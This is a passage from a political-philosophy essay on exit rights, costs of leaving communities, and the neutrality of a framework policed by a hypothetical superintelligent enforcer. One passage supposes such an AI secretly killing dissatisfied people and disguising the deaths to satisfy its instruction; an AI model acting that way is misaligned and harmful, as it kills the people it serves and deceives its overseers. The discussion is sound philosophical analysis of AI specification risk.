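In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry tried to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable costs of leaving by dividing them into three kinds. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself, and no state can prevent them. For example, an excommunicated Catholic can't receive the church's sacraments. Associative costs arise when other people do what they have a right to do, such as no longer inviting someone who has left to dinner. A state could prevent these only by violating their freedom. External costs are further losses that a state can and should prevent.

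Barry calls the unacceptable losses "gratuitous" in the part of the book that Matravers and Pike (2003) reprint in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*. A church may give orders to its members as long as the worst it can do to those who disobey, at least in this world, is expel them. It may run itself autocratically and treat men and women unequally, but it may not have its critics beaten or call on the state to punish them.

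Suppose an accountant leaves a strict church. He can no longer take communion, his sister stops speaking to him, and his boss, who belongs to the church, dismisses him. Barry would call the first loss intrinsic, the second associative, and the third external, since he thinks private firms must give equally qualified people equal access to jobs. An AI that enforced Barry's view would get the accountant his job back but would not intervene in the other two losses.

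This division sorts losses by their cause rather than by how much they hurt. The accountant might find another job in a month and miss communion for the rest of his life. *Liberalism and Membership*, Mitnick's review of Barry's book, quotes Barry's earlier view that religious belief is at the core of a person's identity, and that nothing else will fill the gap if he can't express it. So the cost Barry's state would do nothing about may be the one that keeps most people from leaving.

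Barry's principled reason for this is that, in his view, people's beliefs do not reduce their opportunities. He notes that "opportunity" comes from Portunus, the Roman god of harbours. Sailors have an opportunity to leave port when the wind and tide are right, even if they stay because of a bad omen. By the same reasoning, a woman who thinks she will go to hell if she leaves her community has the same opportunity to leave as an atheist next door. Barry's opponent Bhikhu Parekh holds that a course of action is an opportunity for someone only if her culture disposes her to take it, so on his view the woman may have no opportunity to leave.

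Barry's view is much easier to enforce, because an enforcer can check for physical barriers to leaving without examining anyone's beliefs. Parekh's view would imply that almost every devout community traps its members. But if the enforcer has to find out why people stay, as Bader's test requires, a belief that keeps someone from leaving matters as much as a physical barrier.

A superintelligence would also make it less clear which costs a state can prevent. It might build the accountant a replica of his old chapel and fill it with friendly people who sang the same hymns. He would probably say it wasn't his church. But if it comforted him, some of his intrinsic cost would be preventable, and the enforcer would have to decide whether he was entitled to the replica.

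The other two categories, associative and external, also have unclear boundaries. Apart from whether the threat of shunning is coercion, people don't always have a right to impose the loss itself. If a man changes his religion, his sister may refuse to see him and his wife may divorce him, but most courts wouldn't let her keep their children from him for that reason alone. His loss of family is therefore partly associative and partly external.

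Dismissal is clearly external if his boss runs an ordinary accountancy firm, but less clearly so if the church employs him to look after its collection money. In a commune where everybody farms together and nobody receives wages, working and belonging are the same thing, so losing one's job on leaving may be as intrinsic as losing the sacraments. A community that shares more of its members' lives can therefore describe more of a leaver's losses as simply part of leaving.

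### Who pays more

*The Fair Value of the Freedom of Association* (Grand, 2021) defines a social association, such as a sports club or neighbourhood group, partly as one that members can quit "at no excessive cost". This definition works well for a sports club because hardly anyone loses much by quitting one. But in a community that provides people's homes, work and marriages, the same rules may let one member leave easily and make leaving almost impossible for another.

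Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that women often find it hardest to leave. In many traditional communities, girls get less schooling than boys, marry earlier, and learn to put other people's wishes before their own. Each of these makes it harder to start again elsewhere. The right to leave may therefore protect women least in the communities that treat them worst.

Children make leaving harder for some members than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who care for dependents can sometimes pass the work to somebody else but usually can't end their responsibilities by leaving. Suppose the enforcer gives every leaver 20,000. A single man of twenty-five might live on this for a year while he looks for work. A mother who takes three small children with her might spend it in four months, and if her community keeps the children, she may not leave for any sum.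 The enforcer could give everyone the same money or try to give everyone the same ability to leave, but not both. If it paid the mother more, childless members would be helping to pay for someone else's choice to have children.

Okin also asked why the dissenter should be the one to leave. A devout Catholic woman who wants a say in how her church is run doesn't want to leave it. Offering her exit as the remedy treats the church as belonging to the people who exclude her. Okin would rather give women a real voice inside their communities, so that they could change the rules instead of leaving.

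This would help many people whom no exit grant could help, but the framework would lose much of its variety. The enforcer would have to rewrite the constitutions of most traditional religions to guarantee women a vote in every congregation. Kukathas would see this as a return to the Union of Liberty. Members may have some room to dissent without such an order. Leslie Green, in *Rights of Exit* (1998), cites Denise Réaume's argument that the standards of most large communities are somewhat vague, which lets members argue about what their own tradition requires. Réaume adds that a member who fails to persuade the others must still be free to leave.

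### What the right to leave can justify

Green starts by noting that groups impose restrictions that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them. Churches require members to accept doctrines, and some universities have strict speech codes. When a member complains, people may tell her to "love it or leave it".

A state that made its citizens recite a creed would be tyrannical, but few people object when a church requires this of its members, partly because anyone who disagrees can go to another church and keep her house, her job and her vote. The right to leave can help explain why a church needs fewer limits on its power than a state does.

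It is much less clear that the right to leave can replace all other rights. People don't lose their right to a fair trial because their government lets them emigrate. Kukathas had argued that people may freely accept considerable risks. Green agrees, but thinks the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members of groups need no other rights. This is plainly true of a chess club, but leaving a closed religious community may be harder than moving from Belgium to France.

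Green's comparison is even more awkward for a framework of communities. He is writing about groups inside a state, whose former members still have the state's police, schools and hospitals. A community in the framework may run all of these itself, so leaving it is like leaving a church and a country at once. If the right to leave doesn't justify whatever a state does to its citizens, it can hardly justify whatever such a community does to its members.

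### The Hutterites who changed churches

The hardest cases concern property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony in Manitoba had expelled two men after they joined another church. They had no property of their own and sued for a share of the colony's assets. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, upholding the group's religious autonomy. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented because he thought freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion.

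The Hutterite colony had a reasonable case. Its rules gave nothing to people who left, and common ownership was part of its faith, not a trick for keeping workers. A court that awarded the men a share would have treated the property as belonging partly to each member, which Hutterites deny.

The Hutterite men had worked for the colony, and they lost everything they had helped to produce when they followed their conscience. Locke thought that someone who had only tacitly consented to a government, by owning land under it, could give up the land and leave. But a landowner can sell the land first and keep the money, while a Hutterite has nothing to sell.

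Barry's categories could support either side. If common ownership is part of being a Hutterite, losing the property is intrinsic to ceasing to be one. If the colony could have paid the men something and remained a Hutterite colony, their loss looks gratuitous. The choice depends on which of a religion's practices are essential to it, and the colony and its former members would disagree about that.

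### A colony of one hundred

Communities care so much about what they must pay departing members because the total can be a large part of their assets. Suppose a colony has 100 members and assets worth 20 million, or 200,000 per member. The enforcer could let it give leavers nothing, require a grant of 20,000 each to help them start again, or require a full share of 200,000 each. If 30 members left after a quarrel, the colony would owe them nothing under the first rule, 600,000 under the second, and 6 million under the third.

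| What each leaver receives | Total paid | Assets left | Assets per remaining member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 million | about 286,000 |
| A grant of 20,000 | 600,000 | 19.4 million | about 277,000 |
| A full share of 200,000 | 6 million | 14 million | 200,000 |

When leavers receive nothing, each remaining member becomes about 86,000 richer on paper. This gain could tempt a majority to expel people. Giving leavers a grant barely reduces that incentive, but giving them a full share removes it because each remaining member has exactly as much as before.

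The full share is hard to pay, even if it looks like the fairest rule, because the colony's wealth is in fields, barns and cattle. It may have to sell these quickly and cheaply to raise the 6 million. If it gets only 70 per cent of their value, it must sell assets worth about 8.6 million, which leaves those who stay with about 163,000 each. Members who expect this have a reason to leave before the others do, much as depositors withdraw their savings from a failing bank. Even people who wanted to stay for life might leave because they were afraid of being last.

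The colony could protect itself by paying leavers over twenty years. That would prevent a panic, but a man of sixty might not live to receive his last payment. The colony would also need a rule for newcomers, since otherwise a stranger could join in May and leave in June with 200,000. The obvious rule is to base each share on years of work, but that conflicts with the colony's belief that nobody should receive more for working more. It would also require the colony to record every member's years of work in case they left.

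A grant of 20,000 avoids most of these problems. It would let a leaver rent a room and look for a job, and would seldom ruin the colony. People who think leavers need only a fresh start will find it generous, but those who think leavers own what they helped to build will see it as a tenth of what the colony owes them.

### Evidence from the kibbutzim

Economists have studied something close to this in Israel's kibbutzim, communal villages whose members traditionally shared their income equally and couldn't take a share of the common property when they left. In "The Limits of Equality" (2008), Ran Abramitzky followed individuals between the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses to see who had left. He also compared kibbutzim that had different amounts of wealth after the financial crisis of the 1980s.

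Abramitzky found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, as one would expect if they could earn more in a city. This limited how equally a kibbutz could share. Richer kibbutzim found it easier to keep sharing equally, and he concluded that their wealth locked members in, because they would lose its benefits by leaving. More ideologically committed kibbutzim also remained more equal.

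A rich kibbutz's common wealth pays for good houses and a swimming pool, which make members want to stay, like the first employer's higher wages. Members also forfeit that wealth if they leave, like the pay that the second employer holds back. We can't tell how much each of these matters by counting the people who stay, so these findings don't show that members secretly wanted to go.

The evidence suggests that a rule giving leavers full shares would affect some communities more than others. It would change little in a village of private householders, who can already sell their houses and go. A community that shares everything might lose its best workers and then have to abandon equal sharing. If that happened across the framework, people who wanted to live that way would have fewer places to do it. But letting communities keep leavers' shares would preserve equality partly by making it expensive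 to leave. An enforcer can't choose between these rules without deciding how much people who no longer want communal life should have to give up to help it survive.

### A bill for people who leave

In Alexander's Archipelago, some people who leave an island have to pay UniGov a tax. Without it, a young woman could train as a doctor on an island with high taxes and free universities, then move to one with no taxes as soon as she started to earn. If enough people did this, no island could afford free universities.

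Suppose an island spends 8,000 a year on each child until age eighteen, or 144,000 per child. Each adult then pays 6,000 a year more in taxes than she receives in services. A woman who leaves at twenty-five has paid 42,000, so the island might bill her for the remaining 102,000. A woman who leaves at sixty has paid 252,000, which is 108,000 more than the island spent on her childhood. By the same reasoning, she could claim that the island owes her money. An enforcer that collected the debt but never paid the refund would favour communities over the people who leave them.

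The first woman could also object that she never asked for any of it. A man who moves to an island for an expensive operation and leaves as soon as he can walk has chosen the benefit, but a child hasn't chosen her schooling. If her parents had paid for it directly, few people would let them bill her when she moved out, and it isn't obvious why an island may do so.

Someone leaving the island might also dispute how much she owes for her education. If a quarter of the island's spending went on religious instruction that gave her nightmares, she may think she shouldn't have to pay for it. Her old teachers may think it was the most valuable thing anyone ever gave her. The enforcer would have to decide what her education was worth before it could calculate what she owed.

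A bill of any size can stop people from leaving. Barry says that the Peace of Augsburg, a settlement between Catholic and Protestant rulers in 1555, let subjects emigrate if they couldn't accept their prince's religion. But they had to pay their debts to the prince first, which could be economically impossible. UniGov could avoid this by letting people leave immediately and pay later, out of whatever they earned above a decent minimum. Anyone who stayed poor would pay nothing. This seems the most reasonable version of the tax, though it would still discourage people from leaving for better-paid work, and somebody would have to set the minimum.

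### What staying proves

If the enforcer settled all these costs, a community could say that any of its members could have left. Lazar considers a version of this defence for online platforms. People can switch platforms, so perhaps those who stay have accepted the platform's rules and given its owners the authority to make them.

Lazar answers that staying gives a ruler authority only if the subjects have reasonable alternatives. Somebody who chooses between two awful platforms hasn't authorised either. An alternative is reasonable, in his view, only if its rulers use their power for acceptable ends, follow fair procedures and have the right to govern. So anyone who appeals to exit already needs an account of what makes the use of power acceptable, which the appeal was supposed to make unnecessary.

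For islands, this means that the enforcer can't approve of a harsh island just because boats leave it every day. It also has to inspect the places they go. If every other island is as bad, people's decision to stay proves very little. If a decent island lies an hour away, the harsh one may seem acceptable, but only because its neighbour is well governed. Lazar complains that bad platforms could free-ride on good ones in this way, keeping their users without paying for responsible government. The rulers of a cruel island could defend it by pointing to a kinder neighbour, while that neighbour paid to house the people who fled.

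Someone could reply that Lazar asks too much. A person who chooses a strict monastery over an ordinary suburb still seems to make his own choice, even if he thinks the suburb's council is corrupt. That is a good reason to respect his decision, but it doesn't establish that the abbot has a right to govern him. An enforcer could use a lower standard to decide whether the monk is a prisoner than to decide whether he must obey the abbot.

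Lazar also objects that a right to leave still lets the ruler say "take it or leave it". People who can only leave have no share in deciding how they live together, and he thinks their staying means more if they could also have resisted the rules without suffering much for it. This is close to Okin's argument for a voice, and it applies more strongly to the enforcer, because its rules about what a leaver may take with her are the same on every island.

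## Whether the definitions form a value system

An enforcer's definitions of coercion, voluntary consent, adequate information, a fair baseline and an acceptable cost of leaving might be five disputable but unconnected choices. Town councils make choices like this when they set speed limits, library fines and closing times for bars. People argue about all three, but few people think a council has adopted a value system by setting them. If the enforcer's definitions are similar, it would be an exaggeration to say that the enforcer imposes a value system on everyone.

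### Thirty-two enforcers

Suppose each term has only two settings, a lenient one that asks less of communities and a strict one that asks more.

| Term | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Nobody uses or threatens force against leavers | Nobody threatens to shun them either |
| Consent | A contract binds unless other people wrongly limited the signer's options | A contract never binds anyone who signed for lack of an acceptable alternative |
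| Information | Nobody lies to members about whether they may leave | Every member knows about other communities and can judge them |
| Baseline | Nobody is worse off than if all land had stayed common | Everybody has an equally good share |
| Cost of leaving | Leavers may go empty-handed | Leavers take a share of what they helped to produce |

These five settings can be combined in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so there are 32 possible enforcers. Assume that an enforcer lets a community carry on unchanged only if the community meets all five of the enforcer's settings.

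A hypothetical farming colony threatens to shun anyone who leaves, ends school at fourteen and gives leavers nothing. It has only its fair share of land, and it never holds desperate people to their contracts. The colony fails the strict settings for coercion, information and the cost of leaving, so only an enforcer that is lenient on all three allows it. Either setting for the other two terms would allow the colony, so 4 of the 32 possible enforcers allow it and 28 would make it change. Each of the three practices it gave up would double the number that allowed it, to 8, then 16, then 32.

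A second community, a trading town, binds desperate newcomers to long contracts and owns ten times its share of land, but meets the other three strict settings. Eight of the 32 enforcers allow the town. Only one, which is lenient about everything, allows both the town and the colony. Three allow only the colony, seven allow only the town, and 21 allow neither. Whoever picks the definitions therefore also picks which communities can exist, perhaps without having heard of any of them.

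Although 4 of the 32 enforcers allow the colony, its chance of surviving would be one in eight only if a fair coin toss decided each term. Real designers would have reasons for their choices, and a reason for one strict setting is often a reason for another. If everybody who wanted one strict setting wanted all five, there would be only two enforcers to consider, and one of them would allow the colony. The fraction also depends on how one counts the terms. If we split coercion into threats by neighbours and threats to separate parents from their children, and the colony makes both, the fraction halves, because there are then 64 enforcers and still only 4 that allow the same colony.

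### What the strict settings have in common

In every row of the table, the strict setting helps people who are badly placed to refuse or leave, and somewhat disadvantages people who want their community to continue as it is. The baker can still spend time with his children, although the elders believe they must not eat with him. A girl learns about other islands, although her congregation may shrink as a result. The colony sells barns to pay the people who are leaving. Someone who chose all five strict settings would repeatedly rank individual choice above tradition and the survival of groups.

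This pattern comes partly from how the table defines strictness. An enforcer could instead be strict with people who leave, by holding them to their promises and billing them for their schooling. That would also reflect a ranking of values, with loyalty nearer the top. The lenient column reflects another ranking, which puts existing property, signed agreements and a group's choice of members ahead of the needs of someone with few options.

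The settings also affect one another, whereas speed limits and library fines hardly do. If everyone has an equal share of resources, few people will sign a contract because they lack an acceptable alternative, so the strict rule about consent will seldom matter. If an enforcer is strict about information and lenient about everything else, members will know exactly which options they lack the resources to choose. A designer who set the five terms separately could easily get a result that nobody wanted.

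Mixed settings can be coherent. Otsuka is strict about resources and education, yet would let well-informed adults with fair shares agree to live under an inquisition. He connects these positions because he thinks a fair start makes people's later agreements binding. Somebody who was strict about resources on the colony but lenient about them in the town would also need a reason for the difference. Without one, the town's neighbours would suspect a bribe.

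The definitions therefore form a value system in a limited sense. Anyone who chooses all five has to decide how much individual choice, equality, promises and the survival of groups matter when they conflict, but not whether God exists or what makes a good novel. How substantial the value system is depends on the settings. It is substantial when all five are strict, because many devout people deny that a child's ability to choose her faith is worth the risk that she will lose her faith.

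### Wishes that everybody could satisfy

In the best defence of neutrality, Bader tries to avoid ranking these values by asking which wishes everybody could satisfy at the same time.

Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopians, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Existential utopians want a particular community for themselves and anyone else it attracts. Missionary utopians want everybody to join theirs but will only use persuasion, while imperialistic utopians would use force. The framework has to stop only the imperialists, and its critics suspect that it does so on the moral premise that coercion is wrong.

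Suppose the people of one island want the whole world to have Saturday as its only day of rest, and the people of another want it to be Sunday. Each island can keep its own day at home, but only one of the two wishes about the world can be fulfilled. Bader calls a wish about the community one belongs to self-regarding. He argues that such wishes are the largest non-arbitrary set that everyone could in principle satisfy together. The set excludes wishes about other people's communities, because fulfilling one person's can rule out fulfilling another's. It also excludes wishes about which framework there should be.

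On his account, a utopia must be the best possible world for each person in it. This requires the wishes that count to be compatible, so only self-regarding wishes count. An island that conquers its neighbours makes utopia impossible because it stops them from living in the communities they prefer. Similarly, a chess referee can stop a player from moving her opponent's pieces because there would otherwise be no game, without believing that such moves are wicked.

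This rules out imperialist conduct but not imperialist communities. The Saturday island may keep teaching its children that everyone should rest on Saturdays, as long as it doesn't send soldiers to impose that on others.

Mark Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia*, objects that the communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Eric Mack, reviewing *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, noticed that Nozick's argument admits only utopians who reject coercion, and concluded that in this respect it still depends on the theory of natural rights. Simon Hailwood made a similar complaint. According to Blackwell's synopsis of his book on Nozick, it is hard to justify neutrality, except on pragmatic grounds, without presupposing a partisan ideal.

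Bader accepts Fowler's point about imposed ideals but denies that Nozick relied on unstated moral assumptions. Bader argues that the ban on conquest follows from the definition of a utopia.

This is a good answer about the ban, but it moves the disagreement to the definition of utopia. An enforcer that sinks a conqueror's fleet needs a reason to aim for a world that is best for each person in it. Somebody who thinks the best world is the one God commanded, whether or not its inhabitants like it, has no such reason. Bader admits that people can avoid the argument by judging utopia by an outside standard like this, but he replies that "utopia" would then just be a label for whatever they already valued. That may be true, but an imperialist can stop using the word and still pursue conquest.

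A pragmatic justification would avoid this problem. The two islands might accept neutrality as a truce, since neither can be sure of winning a war. But whoever writes a superintelligence's instructions might be able to win outright, so they would need another reason to let other islands choose their own day of rest.

The encyclopedia suggests excluding imperialists because nobody knows which communities suit which people. Sensible utopians would therefore let everyone experiment and would learn from the results. One objection is that people would learn even more from a contest without rules, because it would show which communities could survive an attack. The encyclopedia answers that the framework is a kind of experiment too, in which peaceful communities discover how to protect themselves from conquerors. They wouldn't discover this under a superintelligent enforcer, because it would protect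 them whatever they did. The enforcer might also be able to predict which community would suit each person, which would reduce the need to experiment. Nor would the argument persuade a man who believes that he has received a revelation, because he doesn't think he is ignorant.

Bader's distinction between kinds of wishes is also difficult to apply inside a community. Forty people want to live in a commune with the nurse who signed for ten years, and she wants to leave. Their wish is about their own community, but the enforcer could classify it as a claim on her life and therefore not self-regarding. It would then have to classify a father's wish for a household in which his children share his faith the same way. Most people's wishes about their own communities include wishes about who else is there and how those people behave. Deciding which of these wishes count as concerning other people's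 lives is very close to the old problem of deciding what harms others, which Alexander's archipelago was supposed to solve.

### What the defence permits

Suppose 30 of an island's 100 members would rather live elsewhere. If the enforcer ferries them to communities they prefer, everybody is where they want to be, but the same is true of the 70 people left if somebody kills the 30 instead. Bader points out that his version of Nozick's argument doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because it covers only the people who exist at a given time. It therefore doesn't forbid killing dissatisfied people.

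An AI instructed to make sure that nobody wished to leave their community could find it easier to kill the people who did than to build better communities. On an island with a gallows, the survivors would probably stay because they were terrified, not because they liked the island. But a superintelligence could kill people painlessly and make each death look natural, so the survivors might never suspect anything.

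Bader restricts his set to wishes about political institutions. Perhaps he could add the wish to stay alive, since everybody could seemingly satisfy it together, but he would need a reason to include it. The dead no longer have wishes that the enforcer could frustrate. Counting the wishes they had while alive would require the judgment that people are owed something that killing takes from them.

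The enforcer could instead judge an island over its members' whole lives. Killing a dissatisfied man at forty still seems to improve the island's record, because it ends his dissatisfaction. To avoid this result, the enforcer would have to compare his life with the longer and happier one he might have had elsewhere, and count the difference as a loss. That is a sensible way to think about death, but it relies on a view about what is bad for people, and the argument was meant to work without one.

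Bader also notes that the argument doesn't rule out forcing people who suffer from weakness of will. For example, if a drinker sincerely prefers to live on an island without alcohol but never gets round to moving, somebody could take him there while he sleeps. Bader concludes that it is most charitable to read Nozick's chapter on utopia as extra support, rather than an independent argument, for a minimal state that the earlier chapters justify by appealing to rights.

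The obvious fix is to add a rule against killing. Hardly anyone would object to it, but it could still make the framework considerably less neutral, because most reasons for the rule also apply to other acts. If killing a woman is wrong because her life is her own, then locking her up is probably wrong too, and so, perhaps, is raising her to believe she has no choice about how to live.

People also disagree about what counts as killing. An island where everyone believes that abortion is murder may report its neighbour's clinic to the enforcer. The neighbour may reply that a ban on abortion would kill women. An island whose faith forbids blood transfusions may let a child die that a hospital could save. Everyone can sincerely accept the rule against killing, and the enforcer would still have to choose between their interpretations of it.

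### Neutral reasons and unequal effects

A defender of the framework could say that this asks too much of neutrality. *Liberal Neutrality* explains that philosophers regularly distinguish limits on the reasons a state may give for its actions from "consequential neutrality", which requires the effects to be neutral too. It adds that people interpret neutrality in far more ways than most discussions recognise.

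No framework could have equal effects on every community. Nozick observed that about 6 per cent of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz. If that share is typical, few people will live in socialist communities under a framework that lets everybody choose. Socialists might be disappointed, but nobody would have adopted the rules to thwart them. Jonathan Wolff's complaint about effects in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia* is more serious. He writes that for many of the old, the sick and the poor, Nozick's minimal state looks more like a nightmare than a dream.

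Neutral reasons are a fair answer to the socialists, since rules don't become biased just because one group keeps losing under them. They are a weaker answer to the poor in Wolff's objection, because a different baseline was possible and somebody had to reject it.

The five definitions also need to be justified, and neutral reasons for them are hard to find. Suppose the colony's elders ask why school must continue past fourteen. If the enforcer says that children should be able to choose their own way of life, it appeals to the value the elders reject. If it says that uneducated leavers would be a burden on other islands, it gives a reason they might accept. But that reason would justify only enough schooling to earn a living, and the elders could offer to pay for the leavers instead. Neutral reasons may therefore support some fairly lenient settings, but they fall well short of justifying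 the strict ones.

### Barry's universal bads

Another reply is that some values aren't in dispute. Brian Barry's list of things that people everywhere treat as bad suggests this. In a passage that Baccarini and Perhat quote, he supports the list by observing that, since the earliest records, people have done "monotonously similar" things to one another out of hatred, for revenge or as punishment. They have hurt, imprisoned, starved, isolated and humiliated their victims, and removed parts of their bodies. He infers that these are "universal bads".

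Punishments are useful evidence because people who want to hurt an enemy have every reason to find out what he minds. If suffering were only a matter of culture, punishments should vary much more than they do. An enforcer could use the list to justify ending torture on any island without asking what the islanders believe about the good life.

But the evidence shows what people hate to suffer, not when it is wrong to make them suffer it. Many of the people in Barry's records thought their victims deserved it. Nearly every society takes away some people's liberty through prison or something like it. People who circumcise a son or scar a daughter's face in a ritual remove or damage part of the child's body, but they may believe they are doing the child good.

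The list also leaves open who has to prevent these bads. It includes being cut off from other people, which supports the baker's claim that the elders threatened him with something terrible but doesn't establish that his neighbours have to talk to him. Universal bads could therefore give the enforcer core cases where almost everyone would support it, while leaving most of the disputes in the table unsettled.

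### Thinner than the alternatives

A defender could also stop claiming neutrality and say only that the framework takes fewer sides than any available alternative. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) repeats Nozick's claim that the framework is compatible with "almost all" utopian visions, and takes "almost" to exclude those based on force and domination. A world theocracy, by comparison, would be compatible with only one utopian vision.

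The LessWrong critic EverythingWrongWithSSC thought that the islands in Alexander's Archipelago are largely irrelevant and that the government decides everything, which is overstated. UniGov decides what nine-year-olds hear about other islands, but not whom they will marry, what they will eat or whether they will pray. A monk and a nudist could both live as they liked under UniGov, but they couldn't both do so under a government run by either of them.

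The comparison is therefore a useful argument against a single creed for everybody, but it is less useful for choosing among the 32 enforcers. The enforcer with five lenient settings allows every community that any other enforcer allows, so by that measure it is the thinnest. But a rule is thin if people with very different values can accept it, and the people who lose out under the lenient settings may be unable to accept them. The baker might say that an enforcer that lets elders do as they please has merely subjected him to the elders' own, thicker system.

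Some enforcers can't be ranked by how thin they are. One that is strict only about coercion forbids communities that threaten to shun people who leave, while one that is strict only about the cost of leaving forbids communities that send them away with no money. Each allows some communities that the other forbids, so calling either one thinner requires a view about whether it is worse to be shunned or penniless.

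This is still the best reply, because those who give it admit that the framework takes sides and still offer most people a reason to accept it. Someone who doesn't know which faith will control the world's only superintelligence has a strong reason to want that superintelligence to leave other faiths alone. But this person would have to want the framework for what it protects, and could no longer tell an imperialist that the framework doesn't take sides against him.

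### How much of this applies to Kukathas

Kukathas's authority does very little, and whether the objection applies to it depends on which version of his theory one considers. The objection applies fully to the version that bans slavery and physical coercion, even though the list of banned practices is short. The authority has to decide whether a labourer who can never repay his debts is a slave, and whether holding a girl down to cut her is coercion. If an elder's conscience requires the cutting, the authority will override it in favour of somebody else's view of harm.

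The Federation of Liberty, in contrast, largely concedes the point. Because it gives up enforcement inside communities, it doesn't need to define voluntary consent, adequate information or an acceptable burden of leaving. It keeps a narrow definition of coercion as aggression, and enough of a theory of property to determine who owns what.

Even this much rests on values. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, an earlier version of the argument, Kukathas (2001) describes libertarianism as a moral doctrine that tries to capture the idea that it is wrong to coerce people who differ about what is good or right. An imperialist would deny this, as would anyone who thinks it is acceptable to coerce slaveholders.

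The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester complains that Kukathas has no theory of liberty and no coherent account of aggression, and that the Federation isn't libertarian at all. If he is right about aggression, the Federation lacks a clear version of the one rule it enforces. In a later article, Kukathas writes that libertarians are primarily committed to non-aggression, and therefore to respecting the property conventions people live by. This could work well among farmers who share a convention. But when herders cut the farmers' fence, each side is following its own convention, and the Federation has to decide which side was the aggressor.

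These disputes are much smaller than those a Union of Liberty would face, so Kukathas avoids most of the objection, but he does so by giving up the guarantee that communities are voluntary. The objection applies to people who want both that guarantee and an enforcer without contestable values. Kukathas doesn't claim to offer both, so the objection gives nobody a reason to reject the Federation, although the man locked in the barn still has his own reason to reject it.

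Someone still has to make the disputed judgments when the central authority stops making them. In Liberty Matters' *Response to Kukathas and Jennings*, the political theorist Jacob Levy quotes Kukathas as saying that people who break away from one authority "cannot avoid replicating the original problem of politics". Their numbers grow, they disagree, and they set up laws and the power to enforce them. Some dissenters will want to leave, while others will want to stay and have an outside power help them. In a federation of a thousand communities, a thousand authorities would decide what counts as coercion. None of them could impose its answer on the rest, but a child born under the cruellest would have no other authority to appeal to.

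A superintelligence that guarded only the borders between these communities would make far fewer decisions than any of the 32 enforcers. It would still have final authority over what counts as aggression, and Kukathas chose the Federation largely because he thinks nobody should have final authority. If smoke from one island's kilns killed the orchards on the next, the superintelligence would have to decide whether that was aggression, and neither island could appeal.

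## Who should settle the definitions

The baker says the elders coerced him by threatening to cut him off from his children, and the elders deny it. Even if they may never agree on what coercion is, they might agree on who should decide. Narveson (2009), in *Must we Choose between Chandran Kukathas's "Two Constructions of Libertarianism"?*, remarks that baseball fans accept an umpire's authority to call a pitch a strike even when they think he got it wrong. There are several ways to appoint an umpire for the framework, or to manage without one.

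### Each community judges itself

The elders could decide what coercion means on their own island. They know its customs, so they can tell whether a threatened shunning would usually last a month or a lifetime, and nobody would be imposing a foreign standard on them. But they would be judging a complaint against themselves, and, like Kukathas's slaveholders, they could find that they had respected everyone's liberty.

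The framework would be better if every community had to publish its definitions before anyone joined, and the AI held it to them. Leaders then couldn't invent a convenient definition when a member tried to leave. This would be fair to adults who read the definitions before joining, but it would do less for people born into the community. Someone would also still have to interpret the published definitions, for example to decide what counts as "cruel pressure" under a ban on it.

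Self-judgment also fails when two communities are involved. Suppose the truck driver reaches another island, where the guards count as kidnappers, although under his old island's definition they were recovering a stolen truck. The enforcer could apply the law of the place where the guards held him, as human courts often do, but that would usually favour the community that somebody is trying to leave.

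### One interpreter for everyone

If a single authority interprets the terms, the baker gets the same answer wherever he was born. Kukathas expects the strongest groups to capture any such authority. If the authority were an AI, they would mostly have to do this through the people who build and instruct it.

Human judges retire, so a faction that fills the court in one decade may lose it in the next. Unless someone can change the AI's instructions, its builders' mistakes are permanent, but every strong group will want to control any changes. Builders can also bias an AI unintentionally. A company whose staff mostly live in one city could easily write that city's idea of a normal childhood into the definition of adequate information.

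If the AI keeps learning from the cases it hears, a large community could also capture it more subtly, by filing thousands of complaints that all use "coercion" in the community's preferred sense. The AI might then come to treat that sense as the ordinary one.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, discuss powerful AI in general rather than enforcers, but they consider an argument for relying on a single system. Several interacting AIs can race to the bottom, collude or reach deadlock, so one well-aligned AI may be easier to make safe. They answer that a lone system is a single point of failure. If its alignment is slightly wrong, or conditions differ from those in its training, there is no backup and there are no rivals to expose the fault. For example, if a single enforcer wrongly took a person's silence for consent, it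 would make that mistake on every island at once, and people would have no island with a different rule to compare with their own.

### Competing enforcers

The American economist Murray Rothbard wanted to replace the state's police and courts with businesses. In EconLog's (2009) summary, police firms would sell subscriptions and hire courts to settle disputes between them, and the courts would attract customers by developing wise and streamlined legal codes. The obvious worry is that the police firms would fight each other.

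Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's "Two Constructions of Libertarianism"*, thinks this kind of anarchy avoids Kukathas's choice between the Federation and the Union. Kukathas says that enforcing liberty everywhere requires one authoritative understanding of it, but Lester thinks competition is both likelier and more desirable. He imagines several agencies enforcing slightly different conceptions of liberty. When they clash, he expects them and their customers to strongly prefer arbitration to violence.

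Lester denies that they would all end up with the same arbitrator. He points out that every married couple was married by some official, but it doesn't follow that one official married them all. Even if one arbitration firm came to dominate, it would still depend on pleasing its customers, so he sees no natural tendency for it to become a state. Nozick, by contrast, expected one protection agency to dominate and become a minimal state. The title of Paul Birch's pamphlet *Anarcho-Capitalism Dissolves into City States* (1998) describes a different outcome. If every city state interpreted liberty for itself, each community would again be its own judge.

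Suppose the baker subscribes to a firm that counts shunning as coercion, and the elders subscribe to one that counts only force. The firms hire an arbitrator to avoid a fight. The elders' island has 400 subscriptions and the baker has one, so his firm has much less to lose by giving way. Lester imagines firms that differ only slightly, and the imbalance might not matter between them because they could often compromise. These two firms have a larger disagreement, over whether the elders may take away a man's children.

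Firms could clash even if they all adopted the same written rule. Kukathas defines aggression in terms of physical violence. Lester objects that, by this definition, a man who quietly steals a garden gnome commits no aggression, but the police who arrest him do. Two firms that both promised to stop aggression but defined it differently could therefore end up on opposite sides, one protecting the thief and the other the gnome's owner.

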